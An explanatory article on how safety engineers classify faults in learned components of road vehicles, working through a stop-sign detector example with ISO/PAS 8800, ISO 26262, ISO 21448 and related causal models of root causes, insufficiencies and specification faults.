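# Classifying machine-learning faults in safety-critical systems by root cause and safety impact

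## Faults, errors, failures and hazards in a learned component

A learned component is software whose behaviour comes from examples rather than hand-written rules. To build one that recognises pedestrians or tumours, developers collect images, label what each one shows, and run a procedure that adjusts a model's parameters until its outputs agree with the labels. Manufacturers use such components in cars, aircraft and medical devices, where a wrong output can injure someone.

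Safety engineers classify these wrong outputs by root cause and by safety impact. Classifying by root cause means tracing the output back to the earliest thing the developers could have changed, whether in the specification, the training data, the building of the model or its use on new inputs. Classifying by safety impact means working out what the output can lead to once the rest of the system has had a chance to correct it. For example, a mislabelled photograph and a dirty lens can both cause a system to miss a stop sign, and missing it for one video frame matters far less than missing it for fifty in a row. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), the automotive specification numbered ISO/PAS 8800, has a clause on each classification. Both classifications depend on a few terms that are near-synonyms in everyday speech and are easier to tell apart when applied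 to a concrete system.

### The stop-sign detector

Hawkins (2025) works through such a system for BSI, the British standards body, in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*. A video camera on an automated vehicle sends each frame first to a pre-processing stage, which evens out light levels, removes sensor noise and resizes the image. This stage can also reject a frame that is too dark or too noisy, or that shows signs of camera damage, and a rejection can put the vehicle into a safe state.

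The detector is the learned component. For each object it finds in a frame, it outputs the corner coordinates of a box and a label for the type of traffic sign inside. These outputs go into an object database together with information from the vehicle's other channels. The database tracks objects over time and estimates their position and trajectory. Its capacity is finite, so it must merge some entries and discard others. A decision component takes the contents of the database as the current state of the world and derives an action, such as braking, for the actuators to carry out.

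### From fault to failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives the standard definitions of failure, error and fault in computing systems. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized" cause of an error, since identifying the cause takes judgement.

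Suppose a bug in the pre-processing code washes out the image when the sun is low. The bug is a fault that stays dormant on most journeys. It becomes active on a bright winter afternoon, when the detector receives a pale frame and outputs no box for a visible stop sign. The missing box is an error. If the database already holds the sign from earlier frames, the car still stops and the error has no further consequence. If not, the car drives through the junction, which is a failure. For learned components, engineers call the circumstance that starts this chain, here the low sun, a triggering condition.

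Avižienis and colleagues give two reasons why many errors never become failures. The first is the system's structure, especially its redundancy, whether intentional or accidental. The second is the system's behaviour, because it may overwrite the wrong value or never use it. Both reasons apply to the stop-sign vehicle. The camera delivers many frames of the same sign, so a single miss is usually harmless, and a better box replaces a slightly misplaced one a moment later.

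Whether something is a fault, an error or a failure depends on the level of the system being described. When one component passes a wrong result to another, the first has failed and the second has received an external fault, but for the vehicle as a whole the wrong result is still an internal error. The same missing bounding box can therefore be called any of the three, and Hawkins does write of "failures" to identify a sign's class. When the learned component is the fixed point of reference, its wrong output or wrong internal state is the error, and a failure occurs only when the surrounding system no longer delivers what was required of it.

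Avižienis and colleagues also judge failure by what the system is for, not only by its written specification. A system can meet its specification in full and still behave unacceptably, in which case the specification itself contains the fault. Sometimes people recognise this only after the failure, from its consequences. Such faults matter more for learned components than for most software, because developers often turn to learning because they cannot fully specify the task.

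### Hazard, harm and risk

A failure does not always endanger people, as when a car ignores a stop sign in an empty car park. Safety engineering therefore uses a second set of terms, which the Korean glossary *ISO 26262 용어* reproduces from the automotive standard ISO 26262. Harm is physical injury or damage to people's health, a hazard is a potential source of harm, and risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. A car that enters a junction without stopping is a hazard whether or not another car is crossing. Injuries to the occupants in a collision are harm, and the risk depends on how often the car fails to stop, how often there is cross traffic and how severe the collisions are.

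ISO 26262 defines a hazard as a source of harm caused by malfunctioning behaviour, and a note beside the definition gives a wider sense that does not require a malfunction. The wider sense is more useful for learned components. For example, a detector that misses a sign at a foggy junction because its training images contained no fog has not malfunctioned in the ordinary sense, but the miss is as dangerous as one caused by a malfunction.

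### Three safety requirements

Hawkins derives the detector's requirements from vehicle-level hazards. The analysis begins with a tolerable number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles. Dividing this by the number of signs the vehicle is expected to encounter over that distance gives a tolerable probability of missing any one sign. To complete the first requirement, the system architect specifies how many frames of detection the decision component needs for each sign, and vehicle dynamics determine how far away detection must begin.

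- **SR1:** the component shall correctly detect stop signs on the vehicle's planned path, in their correct location, in 95% of the frames in which a stop sign exists within 80 metres.

Hawkins gives neither the tolerable number of misses nor the frame rate, so readers cannot recompute the 95% from the document, but a rough calculation shows how the two figures in SR1 work together. A car travelling at speed $v$ and braking at a steady rate $a$ stops in a distance of $v^2/2a$. At 50 km/h and a gentle 3 m/s², that is about 32 metres. The car then has 48 metres, or roughly three and a half seconds, before it must begin to brake, and a camera running at thirty frames a second supplies about a hundred frames in that time. At 72 km/h the stopping distance grows to 67 metres and only about twenty frames remain, so the redundancy that makes single errors harmless shrinks quickly as speed increases.

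False detections are dangerous too. If the detector labels a tree or an advertising board as a stop sign, a car that brakes in response risks a rear-end collision, and other drivers may overtake it suddenly.

- **SR2:** where no stop sign exists at the location on the planned path, the component "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame".

The sentence could mean that the component must report no detection in more than 99% of such frames, or that it must not make false detections with more than 99% confidence. The parallel with SR1 suggests the first reading. At thirty frames a second, a 1% rate of false detections would then produce about one every three seconds. That is tolerable only if later components require several frames to agree or check the detection against something else, such as the vehicle's GPS location, which Hawkins mentions.

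- **SR3:** the system shall detect stop signs within 1.2 metres of their true position.

A sign's position helps determine which traffic it applies to. If the detector wrongly locates a sign for motorway exit traffic above the main carriageway, cars that should have kept going may brake abruptly.

### Broken parts, wrong designs and things that work as built

Engineers have long divided faults into random hardware faults and systematic faults, according to how they arise. A random hardware fault occurs at an unpredictable time in a physical part, for example when a memory cell wears out or radiation flips a bit in the chip that runs the detector. It affects individual cars rather than every car of the same design, and duplicate parts help because identical parts seldom break at the same moment. A systematic fault comes from a mistake in design or manufacture, such as a line of pre-processing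 code that swaps two colour channels. Every car with that software has the fault, and a second copy of the code would have it too. Engineers address systematic faults through careful development, review and testing, or by adding a second channel with a different design.

A functional insufficiency differs from both because the chip computes correctly and the code does what its programmers intended, yet the vehicle still behaves dangerously under certain conditions. The detector that misses signs in fog is an example. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) describes two forms. The technology may have a performance limitation, such as a camera that cannot resolve a distant sign in rain, or the specification may omit a situation that the vehicle will meet.

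Avižienis and colleagues call any cause of an error a fault, including deliberate decisions, such as trade-offs made for speed, that people recognise as faults only after something has gone wrong. The automotive standards separate insufficiencies from faults because they need different remedies. Replacing the chip or correcting the code would not solve the fog problem, but collecting other data, adding a different sensor or keeping the vehicle out of dense fog might.

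The boundary between a defect and an insufficiency is less clear in learned components than in brakes or wiring. A thousand mislabelled training photographs look like an ordinary defect, introduced by mistake. A training set with too few foggy photographs looks more like an insufficiency, since each photograph in it is sound. Both affect the finished model by changing what it computes, and an engineer who has only the model's outputs may be unable to tell which one caused a wrong output.

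### How a supervised model comes about

Developers build the stop-sign detector through supervised learning, in which they show a model inputs together with the right answers. The process has five steps, and a mistake can occur at any of them.

Developers start with the specification, where they translate requirements about roads and metres into something they can measure on images. Hawkins uses mean average precision, a score between 0 and 1 that combines how many of the signs the detector finds, how many of its detections are right and how well its boxes overlap the true ones. The detector must score at least 0.90 across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, darkness, sign obstruction and sign damage. At this stage, the developers may leave out a condition that occurs on real roads, or choose a metric on which a detector can pass while violating SR1, SR2 or SR3.

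Next the developers collect and label data. Hawkins's example uses about 52,000 images from German roads, with 43 classes of sign, for a vehicle that will drive in Britain. People draw most of the bounding boxes by hand. The images may come from the wrong places or lack some kinds of weather, and the labellers may make mistakes.

For the training itself, Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, give a compact description. The training set consists of pairs $(x_i, u_i)$, where $x_i$ is an input such as an image and $u_i$ is its correct answer. The developers choose a family of functions $h_\theta$, for example neural networks of a certain shape, whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers $\theta$. A training algorithm then searches for values of $\theta$ that bring $h_\theta$ as close as possible to the unknown target function $f$, which would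 give the right answer for every input. The function that comes out at the end can miss the target for three separate reasons:

- The best function in the chosen family may still differ from $f$. This distance is the approximation error, and it depends on the choice of family.
- The training set is only a sample of all possible inputs, so the best function that it allows may differ from the best in the family. This is the estimation error, also known as the generalisation error.
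- The algorithm may stop before it reaches even that function. This is the optimisation error.

Delseny and colleagues warn that "error" in this theory is unrelated to the error in the chain of fault, error and failure. The theoretical errors are distances between functions, and some distance is normal in every trained model. They correspond most closely to insufficiencies, since they can be present even when everyone has done the work properly. A model can also have ordinary faults, such as a bug in the training code. Hawkins's developers also start from a network that had been used in an autonomous truck. Reusing a network is a common way to save time and computation, but the new network may inherit any weakness of the old one.

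Hawkins's developers next test many candidate models on a fifth of the images in each class, which they have set aside, and pick the model with the best balance between missed and false detections. People who took no part in the development then put together a separate verification set with additional images of extreme and difficult conditions. The chosen model keeps its score of 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5 on the testers' scale. But if the test images have the same gap as the training images, the score stays high and testing doesn't reveal the gap.

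The last step is inference, when the finished model runs in the vehicle and computes outputs for new frames. Delseny and colleagues confine their analysis to models that stop learning before the system enters service. The stop-sign detector is such a model, so its weights stay fixed while its operating conditions change. Mud may cover the lens, or a road authority may introduce a new sign design. The vehicle's computer may also differ from the one on which the developers tested the model.

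### Which standard covers what

For road vehicles, three documents each cover part of these problems. The oldest is ISO 26262, first published in 2011. Its 2018 edition, *Road vehicles — Functional safety*, addresses hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems, and names systematic failures and random hardware failures as the sources of risk. The first edition stated that it did not address the nominal performance of such systems, meaning how well they do their job when nothing is wrong with them. A marked-up comparison from ISO shows that the 2018 edition drops this sentence but keeps the restriction to malfunctioning behaviour.

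ISO 21448 fills this gap by addressing the "safety of the intended functionality", which covers functional insufficiencies and the conditions that turn them into hazardous behaviour. It applies where safety depends on a vehicle's proper awareness of its surroundings, built from sensors and algorithms, as in emergency braking or automated driving. ISO gives the example of an engine control unit that uses AI to improve its performance, which falls outside ISO 21448 but within ISO/PAS 8800. Skoglund and colleagues similarly assessed a learned estimator of battery charge with ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 alone, because it uses no complex sensors such as cameras or radar.

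ISO/PAS 8800 appeared in December 2024 and covers the AI elements of a vehicle under both headings. It tailors or extends ISO 26262 for malfunctions of an AI system and extends ISO 21448 for its insufficiencies. The scope that ISO gives for it names output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors. The boundary runs through the middle of the stop-sign system. As Skoglund and colleagues explain, a pre-processing stage without any AI stays under ISO 26262 even when it forms part of an AI system, while the trained model comes under ISO/PAS 8800. With some invented examples, the division looks like this:

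| Element | Malfunction | Functional insufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Dead pixels: ISO 26262 | Too little resolution for a sign at 80 metres: ISO 21448 |
| Pre-processing, ordinary code | A bug that crops the frame wrongly: ISO 26262 | A noise filter that smooths away small signs: ISO 21448 |
| Detector, trained model | Corrupted weights: ISO 26262, with ISO/PAS 8800 | Missed signs in dense fog: ISO 21448, with ISO/PAS 8800 |
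| Decision component, ordinary code | A program crash: ISO 26262 | A rule that needs more frames than a fast approach supplies: ISO 21448 |

Hawkins's use case covers only the right-hand column of the detector's row, on the assumption that somebody else deals with random hardware failures and with systematic faults in the computer that runs the model.

ISO/PAS 8800 is a Publicly Available Specification, which ranks below a full international standard. The Serbian standards body's catalogue entry for the ISO document shows that it entered the stage "to be revised" in February 2026. ISO/PAS 8800 leaves hazard analysis to the vehicle level, where ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 already provide for it, so the detector's developers receive requirements such as SR1 from outside. The specification provides its own causal model for tracing a violation of these requirements back to its source.

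## How a root cause leads to a hazard, and which classes of cause are distinguished

Clause 6.7 of ISO/PAS 8800 sets out this causal model in three parts. Clause 6.7.1 describes a cause-and-effect chain, clause 6.7.2 divides root causes into classes, and clause 6.7.3 classifies errors by their safety impact. ISO (2024) sells the full text for 227 Swiss francs, and the free preview stops before clause 6. Readers without a copy have to rely on the table of contents and on authors who quote or summarise the clause, who quote part of the chain directly but only hint at the classes.

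### The chain in clause 6.7.1

UL, a testing and certification company, describes the chain from root cause to hazard as a way to identify the root causes of functional insufficiencies. The chain begins with the root cause, which is the reason a fault or insufficiency exists. *Output Type Before Quality* (Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues, 2026) quotes the central step, in which a triggering condition "activates a fault or a functional insufficiency, resulting in an AI error". One component's error can then propagate through the AI system and lead to hazardous behaviour.

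Suppose an automated car approaches a junction in dense fog and its detector misses the stop sign. The root cause is that nobody had asked the data collectors for images taken in dense fog. They delivered good images of clear and slightly hazy roads, and training went as planned, but the finished model gives low scores to signs that barely stand out from their background. This weakness is a functional insufficiency, which is present in every car with this model but has no effect on clear days.

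Dense fog is the triggering condition, not the root cause. Developers cannot change the weather, only how well the model performs in fog or whether the car drives in it. People easily mistake the fog for the root cause because it was what was different that day.

The AI error occurs when the fog triggers the insufficiency and the detector outputs no box for a sign that is there. The object database holds no earlier sighting of the sign, so the decision component receives no information about a stop sign at the junction and keeps the car moving. The resulting hazard is that the car enters the junction without stopping. Not every error leads to a hazard, and clause 6.7.3 classifies errors by what they can lead to.

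A functional insufficiency is a lasting property of a model, and errors are events that it produces. The chain works better if the two stay separate, because a model with an insufficiency in fog can go years without making an error if it is never used in fog, then make thousands in one foggy morning. They are easy to confuse, and *Navigating AI Safety with ISO 8800* (Mickle and Nelson, 2025), a set of webinar slides on the specification, merges them by describing a functional insufficiency as "a systematic safety-related error" of a component that consists of an AI model.

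A fault can take the place of the insufficiency in this chain. If radiation has flipped a bit in one of the detector's stored weights, the triggering condition is any frame for which that weight matters, and the error may again be a missing box. The rest of the chain is the same, so engineers cannot tell the cause from the missing box alone. Clause 13, on safety analysis, nevertheless requires them to identify the errors, faults and insufficiencies. Priyadershi and colleagues point out that SHAP, a popular explanation method, only ranks influential features and does not show which causes lead to which effects.

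### Burton's causal model

*A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) presented a similar model two years before the specification. It adapts Avižienis and colleagues' concepts of fault, error and failure to supervised learning. Burton distinguishes the trained model, $M_M$, from the ML system, $M_S$, which also includes the training data, the architecture, the training settings and a post-processing step. The post-processing step is meant to prevent, detect or compensate for the model's errors, for example, by suppressing outputs for inputs unlike the training data, repeating a calculation by a different method, or checking whether a result is plausible.

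In Burton's model, limitations in the training data or the architecture cause insufficiencies in the trained model, and certain inputs trigger these insufficiencies and produce wrong outputs. A safety-related failure occurs when post-processing does not compensate enough for a wrong output, which can then lead to an unsafe action. Faults in the computer or software that runs the trained model could start a similar chain, but Burton leaves those to existing functional safety standards. His model is therefore narrower than clause 6.7.1, which covers both faults and insufficiencies.

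The model is useful because it shows where each safety measure acts. Collecting foggy images is a design-time measure that removes a cause. Checking the detector's output against a map is an operation-time measure that stops an error from becoming a failure. Burton also asks analysts to look for factors that weaken these measures. For example, dense fog is rare, so images of it are hard to collect. Nobody can easily explain why the detector misses a particular sign, which also makes a good plausibility check harder to design.

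#### The safety contract

To decide which outputs count as failures, engineers need a definition of acceptable behaviour. Burton uses a contract that consists of assumptions and guarantees:

$$\forall i \in I.\; A(i) \Rightarrow G(i, M_S(i))$$

Here $I$ is the set of all possible inputs and $i$ is one of them, such as a camera frame. $A(i)$ means that the frame meets the assumptions, for instance that the lens is clean and a sign stands within 80 metres. $M_S(i)$ is the system's output for that frame. $G(i, M_S(i))$ means that the output meets the guarantees, for instance that it contains a correctly labelled box in the right place. The formula means that whenever an input meets the assumptions, the output meets the guarantees.

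Guarantees can cover more than correct labels. Burton lists the range of objects and distances that the system must handle, limits on the error rate and the number of consecutive errors, and robustness to small changes such as sensor noise. He also includes the reliability of the model's confidence scores. For example, about 80% of detections with a confidence of 0.8 should be correct.

Nobody can prove the contract for every possible frame, so Burton replaces it with a condition on probability:

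$$\frac{\sum_{A(i)\,\wedge\,G(i, M_S(i))} p(i)}{\sum_{A(i)} p(i)} \geq AC$$

$p(i)$ is the probability of encountering input $i$ in the operational design domain. The denominator is the total probability of inputs that satisfy the assumptions, and the numerator is the total probability of those for which the system also meets its guarantees. The fraction is therefore the probability that the system meets its guarantees, given that its assumptions hold. $AC$ is the acceptance criterion, the lowest value of this probability that engineers will accept. For the first stop-sign requirement, SR1, it would be 0.95.

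The difficulty is that nobody knows these probabilities for real roads. In practice testers count failures in a sample, and here $I$ changes its meaning from all possible inputs to the inputs actually measured:

$$\lambda_{MS} = \frac{\#\{i \in I : A(i) \wedge \neg G(i, M_S(i))\}}{\#\{i \in I : A(i)\}}, \qquad 1 - \lambda_{MS} > AC$$

The symbol $\#$ counts the members of a set and $\neg$ means "not". The measured failure rate $\lambda_{MS}$ is the number of inputs on which the system broke a guarantee, divided by the number on which its assumptions held. The system passes if the share of successes exceeds the acceptance criterion.

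#### What the measured rate depends on

Counting treats every frame in the sample as equally likely, which can affect whether a detector passes. Suppose, for illustration, that testers use 20,000 frames that contain a stop sign, of which 1,000 are foggy. The detector misses the sign in 30% of the foggy frames (300 misses) and 2% of the others (380 misses). Its measured failure rate is $680/20{,}000 = 0.034$, and it passes with a success rate of 96.6%. On a coastal route where 15% of the frames are foggy, its failure rate would be $0.15 \times 0.30 + 0.85 \times 0.02 = 0.062$, and it would fail.

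O'Brien (2025), in *AI & Safety in Automotive Applications*, writes this calculation as a general formula, $\lambda_O = \sum_{x \in O} \lambda(x)\,p_O(x)$. The failure rate in a domain $O$ is the sum of the failure rates in each context $x$, such as fog or darkness, each weighted by how often that context occurs in $O$. Engineers can use the formula to estimate the rate for a new region without repeating every test, provided they have identified the contexts that affect the model. If they had not separated foggy frames from clear ones, they would have only the overall rate of 3.4% and could not foresee the higher rate on the coast.

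The measured failure rate also depends on the contract's assumptions. If they exclude dense fog, the foggy frames drop out of both counts and the rate falls to 2%, although the model has not changed. Something else in the vehicle must then recognise dense fog and keep the vehicle from relying on the detector's output there. Burton notes that the assumptions need their own safety argument, to show that they are valid and stay valid in operation, but he does not develop one.

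Low target rates also make the estimate harder. If the tolerable failure rate were one in a million, 20,000 frames would probably include no failures whether the true rate was one in a million or ten times as high. Burton therefore asks, in addition to counting failures, for evidence about the insufficiencies and how well the post-processing contains them.

### The classes of root cause

Clause 6.7.2 is titled "Root cause classes" and is about a page long, according to ISO's table of contents. Priyadershi and colleagues cite it as a basis for distinguishing root causes from symptoms, but acknowledge that they inferred this requirement from the text, which does not state it word for word. Neither they nor Mickle and Nelson reproduce the list of classes.

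The closest published substitute is Mickle and Nelson's slide on functional insufficiencies, which names three causes and links each to a clause of ISO/PAS 8800:

- data-related issues, such as the strategy for collecting data (clause 11)
- design-related issues, such as how developers optimise the model's parameters (clause 10)
- insufficiencies in the specification of requirements (clause 9)

The slide does not cite clause 6.7.2, so the official classes may differ in number or wording. When deriving safety requirements, Mickle and Nelson also list functional insufficiencies related to field data as a source alongside these three.

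The classes for specification, training data and model building have no obvious place for causes that arise after development. Some of these causes are triggering conditions. For example, mud on the lens triggers an insufficiency if the developers should have prepared the detector for it. But if the vehicle's chip rounds numbers differently from the computer on which the developers tested the model, the cause lies in how the model runs. A fourth class, inference, covers such cases.

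#### The cross-industry report

The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) reproduces ISO/IEC TR 5469, an international technical report that applies to every industry. It recommends that analysts work with fault models. A fault model is a simplified description of the things that can go wrong, and often treats several different effects as one fault. Analysts apply it to every element of the system so that they do not overlook one. For machine learning, the report names four aspects that a fault model should consider:

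- the datasets for training, validation and test
- the model
- the learning process
- the connection between the machine-learning life cycle and the safety life cycle

The list is similar to Mickle and Nelson's, but it separates the model from the learning process and includes the test data. A gap in the test data can only keep the developers from finding out that the detector misses signs, whereas a gap in the training data can cause the misses. In the foggy case, a test set without dense fog helps explain why the manufacturer released the model, but the model would have been just as weak with a better test set.

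The technical report also divides the making and use of an AI system into three stages: acquiring data, inducing knowledge from data and human expertise, and processing to generate outputs. Inference belongs to the last stage. Specification is not a separate stage, although the report discusses vague specifications elsewhere.

TR 5469 gives guidance and contains no requirements. O'Brien, a safety engineer at the certification company exida, said in September 2025 that its content would enter the next version of IEC 61508, the general functional safety standard, as requirements. Mickle and Nelson expected in April 2025 that a new document, ISO/IEC TS 22440, would replace TR 5469.

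#### The aviation process

The concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (2024), from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), describes a W-shaped development process that runs from requirements through data management and training to implementation and verification. A cause can arise at any of these steps, though the steps are not themselves classes of cause. The most useful difference from the other schemes is that EASA separates the trained model from the inference model, the version converted to run on the aircraft's hardware. Developers have to verify both. For instance, compressing the stop-sign detector to fit a smaller chip could make it miss distant signs, even if the original worked correctly.

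| Where the cause arises | Mickle and Nelson | Bureau of Indian Standards (TR 5469) | Burton | EASA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | Insufficient requirements | Link between the two life cycles, in part | Insufficiencies in the safety requirements, mentioned but not developed | Requirements for the learned component |
| Training data | Data-related issues | Datasets, including test data | Limitations in the training data | Data management |
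| Model building | Design-related issues | Model and learning process | Limitations in the architecture | Learning process and training |
| Inference | No separate cause | Processing stage | Left to functional safety standards | Implementation and the inference model |

The schemes agree most closely on data and model building, and less on specification and inference, where responsibility often passes from the people who train the model to those who design the rest of the vehicle.

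### Whether a learned model can have faults

The chain in clause 6.7.1 allows for both faults and functional insufficiencies. It is possible to argue, however, that a trained model can have only insufficiencies:

1. A fault is something that causes a deviation from a specification.
2. No specification fixes a learned model's output for every input. It only limits how often the model may be wrong.
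3. A wrong output within that limit therefore deviates from nothing in the specification.
4. So a model that stays within its limit has no faults, however dangerous some of its outputs are.

If the argument were sound, engineers would have no reason to look for faults in a model that met its target, and they could handle all remaining problems under ISO 21448.

#### Must a fault cause a deviation from a specification?

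*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) notes that standards define fault, error and failure inconsistently, and adopts the definitions in the software vocabulary ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765. In that vocabulary, an error can be a human action that produces an incorrect result, and a fault is the manifestation of an error in a software system. The error comes before the fault, which reverses the order used by Avižienis and colleagues. If a labeller marks a stop sign as a give-way sign, the slip is an error, and the wrong label is a fault if the dataset counts as part of the software. The fault then exists before anyone trains a model or compares its outputs with a specification.

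Avižienis and colleagues also reject the premise, since they allow the specification itself to contain a fault. TR 5469 adopts a similar idea from IEC 61508, defining a systematic failure as one deterministically related to a cause that can be removed only by changing the design, the manufacturing process, the documentation or something similar. Missing a sign because the training data lacked fog arguably fits this definition, whatever the specification said about fog.

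#### Does the specification leave the right output open?

Burton accepts that, except in trivial applications, nobody can write down the correct output for every input. TR 5469 gives the example of a requirement to detect all pedestrians, for which developers would have to define every form a pedestrian can take, including a person in a wheelchair. But it also mentions industrial standards, such as IEC 61496, that break person detection down into measurable functions, in which a certain number of pixels or samples must return a value within a stated tolerance. How much a specification leaves open therefore depends partly on how much work goes into writing it.

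Stop signs leave less room for doubt than pedestrians do. Road authorities prescribe their shape, colour and lettering, so two people who look at a frame will nearly always agree on whether it contains a stop sign. But nobody can write down a rule for getting from the pixels to the answer. The premise is plausible because it confuses having a right answer with having a rule for computing it. A task can have a right answer for each input even when no one can state such a rule, and supervised learning depends on this, since every training image comes with a label.

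Burton and O'Brien both describe the training data as taking over the role of a detailed specification. On that view, the data specifies the output for thousands of individual images, so a wrong label is a mistake in the specification, and a model that reproduces it is doing what its developers specified.

#### Does a wrong output within the allowed rate deviate from anything?

The weakest step is treating a single missed sign as a deviation from the guarantee, because SR1 allows the detector to miss the sign in 5% of frames, so no single miss violates SR1. But to calculate that percentage, testers must first decide whether the detector was right in each frame. In Burton's notation, they count the frames on which $G$ was false. Each of these frames is a deviation from the guarantee, even when the total stays within the acceptance criterion.

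Engineers also set a tolerable rate for random hardware faults, but a chip that fails within that rate is still faulty. The tolerable rate is the amount of risk people are willing to accept, while the guarantee determines which outputs are correct. ISO 26262 defines an error as a discrepancy from the "true, specified or theoretically correct" value, so a specification is only one possible reference for correctness.

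An overall rate can also hide a serious problem. If testers pool the frames from all signs, a detector that always misses one sign in twenty and always detects the others could meet the 95% in SR1, yet the car would run one stop sign in twenty. Mickle and Nelson's example of a safety requirement guards against this by requiring that a detector miss a nearby pedestrian twice in a row less than once in a million hours. Under such a requirement, some outputs that the overall rate allows do deviate from the specification.

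A wrong output does not prove that there is a fault, because even a model trained correctly on sound data will be wrong on some inputs. This does not mean that models cannot have faults.

#### Faults without new failure modes

*An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) argues that machine learning introduces new types of fault but no new failure modes. A hand-written stop-sign detector, for example, is not trained, so it cannot suffer from wrong labels or a badly chosen learning algorithm. But hand-written and learned detectors can fail in the same ways, by missing a sign, reporting one that is not there or putting it in the wrong place. If this is right, analysts who study how the component's failures affect the vehicle can keep the existing list of failure modes, and only those who look for the causes of the failures need a new list of fault types.

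Whether the claim holds depends on the level at which one describes the component. Burton suggests treating the types of insufficiency inside the model as the failure modes, and at that level machine learning does introduce new ones. At the level of outputs, which is what matters for the object database, Salay and colleagues' view holds up well. Learning changes which signs the detector misses and how predictable the misses are, but a missed sign has the same effect on the database whether or not the detector was learned.

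Defenders of the insufficiency view can reply that "fault" is the wrong word for most of these causes. According to the introduction to ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022), a system's intended functionality can cause hazardous behaviour even when the system has none of the faults that ISO 26262 addresses. In the foggy case, no part is broken. Engineers also try to remove a fault entirely, whereas they can only reduce an insufficiency until the remaining risk is acceptable.

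This reply is convincing for gaps in the data but much less so for wrong labels, because someone can find and correct each one. Whether a data problem counts as a fault or an insufficiency also depends on the written requirements. If the data requirement calls for 2,000 images in dense fog and the collectors deliver 500, the dataset is defective because it does not meet the requirement. If no requirement mentions fog, the same 500 images are at most an insufficiency. As Mickle and Nelson explain, developers who follow ISO/PAS 8800 have to write dataset requirements that they can trace to the safety requirements. The more precise the dataset requirements are, the more insufficiencies become faults that a reviewer can find before training starts.

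### Where the search for a root cause stops

Every cause of the missed sign in the fog has a further cause, and nothing in the chain marks one of them as the root. The detector missed the sign because the training images contained no dense fog. The collectors supplied none because the data requirement asked only for "fog", and light haze satisfied it. The requirement specified no density because the definition of the operational design domain listed fog without a visibility range. The people who wrote that definition may have had little time, perhaps because of a budget decision, or may have worked from the weather records of a region where dense fog is rare.

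The choice affects both the class of the cause and its remedy:

| Where the search stops | Class of root cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| No images of dense fog | Training data | Collect and label such images |
| Data requirement without a density | Specification, or training data if one follows the clauses of ISO/PAS 8800 | State densities and numbers of images |
| Domain definition without a visibility range | Specification | Set a minimum visibility for the vehicle |

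Two competent engineers could therefore agree on every fact and still classify the same missed sign differently. A company that compares causes from year to year would then be measuring its investigators' habits as much as the quality of its data.

A stopping rule prevents this by defining the root cause as the earliest cause in the chain that the developers could have changed to prevent the error. The weather doesn't qualify because the developers could not have changed it. The budget decision doesn't qualify either if it belonged to managers outside development, although it may still belong in the incident report. The domain definition qualifies because the developers could have included a visibility range in it. The people writing the data requirement would then have known what to ask for, and the collectors would have known what to deliver, so the missed sign is classified under specification.

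To apply the rule, investigators have to assume that the later steps would have been carried out correctly, because a better domain definition would not have helped if the collectors had ignored it. If the definition and the data requirement had both specified dense fog but the collectors had failed to supply the images, the earliest cause would be data collection, and the fault would be classed under training data. If the images had been supplied but the network had been too small to learn from them, the cause would be in model building.

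The rule also requires a decision on who counts as a developer. The team that builds the detector receives its safety requirements from the vehicle level and may regard the domain definition as given. If only that team counts, the earliest cause within the developer's control is the data requirement. Hawkins describes a less rigid division, in which the domain definition grows as developers learn which features of the environment affect the detector, and they report known insufficiencies back to the vehicle level. A team that could have questioned the definition shares responsibility for it. When a supplier builds the detector for a vehicle manufacturer, the two companies would do well to agree on who counts as a developer before an incident, because the label may affect who pays for the correction.

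Some errors have more than one root cause. For example, the foggy frames would not have reached the detector if the pre-processing stage had had a criterion for rejecting frames with low contrast. The lack of this criterion and the gap in the training images did not cause each other. Each is the earliest changeable cause on its own branch, so investigators need to record both.

The later causes still matter after the earliest one has been found. Correcting the domain definition helps with the next model but does not change the current one. The manufacturer still has to collect the foggy images and retrain the detector, or keep its vehicles out of dense fog until it has.

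## Faults in the specification

A specification insufficiency is an incomplete, ambiguous or wrong statement of what the component must do. For example, the domain definition had no visibility range, which led to the missed sign in dense fog. Avižienis and colleagues count such insufficiencies as faults, so "specification fault" means the same thing here.

Testers have trouble finding these faults because they normally test against the specification, so a detector that meets a wrong requirement will pass.

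### What can be wrong with a specification

The simplest gap in a specification is an object or situation that nobody listed. Hawkins leaves snow off the list of conditions in which the detector must maintain its score. He calls the list simplified, so the omission is not an oversight, but a manufacturer who copied the list would have no requirement for snow. An example of an object that might be missing is the round "STOP" sign on a pole that British school-crossing patrols use to halt traffic. Somebody has to decide whether SR1, the requirement to detect stop signs, covers it.

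No such list is ever complete. For categories that rules cannot fully define, such as "pedestrian", Salay and colleagues recommend partial specifications where possible. For instance, a rule that pedestrians are less than nine feet tall lets software discard any taller detection. This removes some wrong outputs but does not help anyone notice that snow is missing from the list.

A specification can also set the boundary of the operational design domain in the wrong place. For example, a car braking at the gentle 3 m/s² assumed earlier can stop within the 80 metres in SR1 only if it is travelling at 79 km/h or less. If the domain includes roads where the car travels at 90 km/h, the car needs 104 metres to stop, and a detector that satisfies SR1 may still report the sign too late. Someone has to compare the domain definition with SR1 to notice the fault, because neither looks wrong on its own.

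Sometimes the developers train the model on a proxy for the target they intended. For example, SR1 concerns stop signs on the vehicle's planned path, but the labels in the training images record only the type of sign in each box, not which traffic it applies to. Even a detector that has learned these labels perfectly will report a stop sign that faces a side road, and later components have to work out from the sign's position that the car may ignore it.

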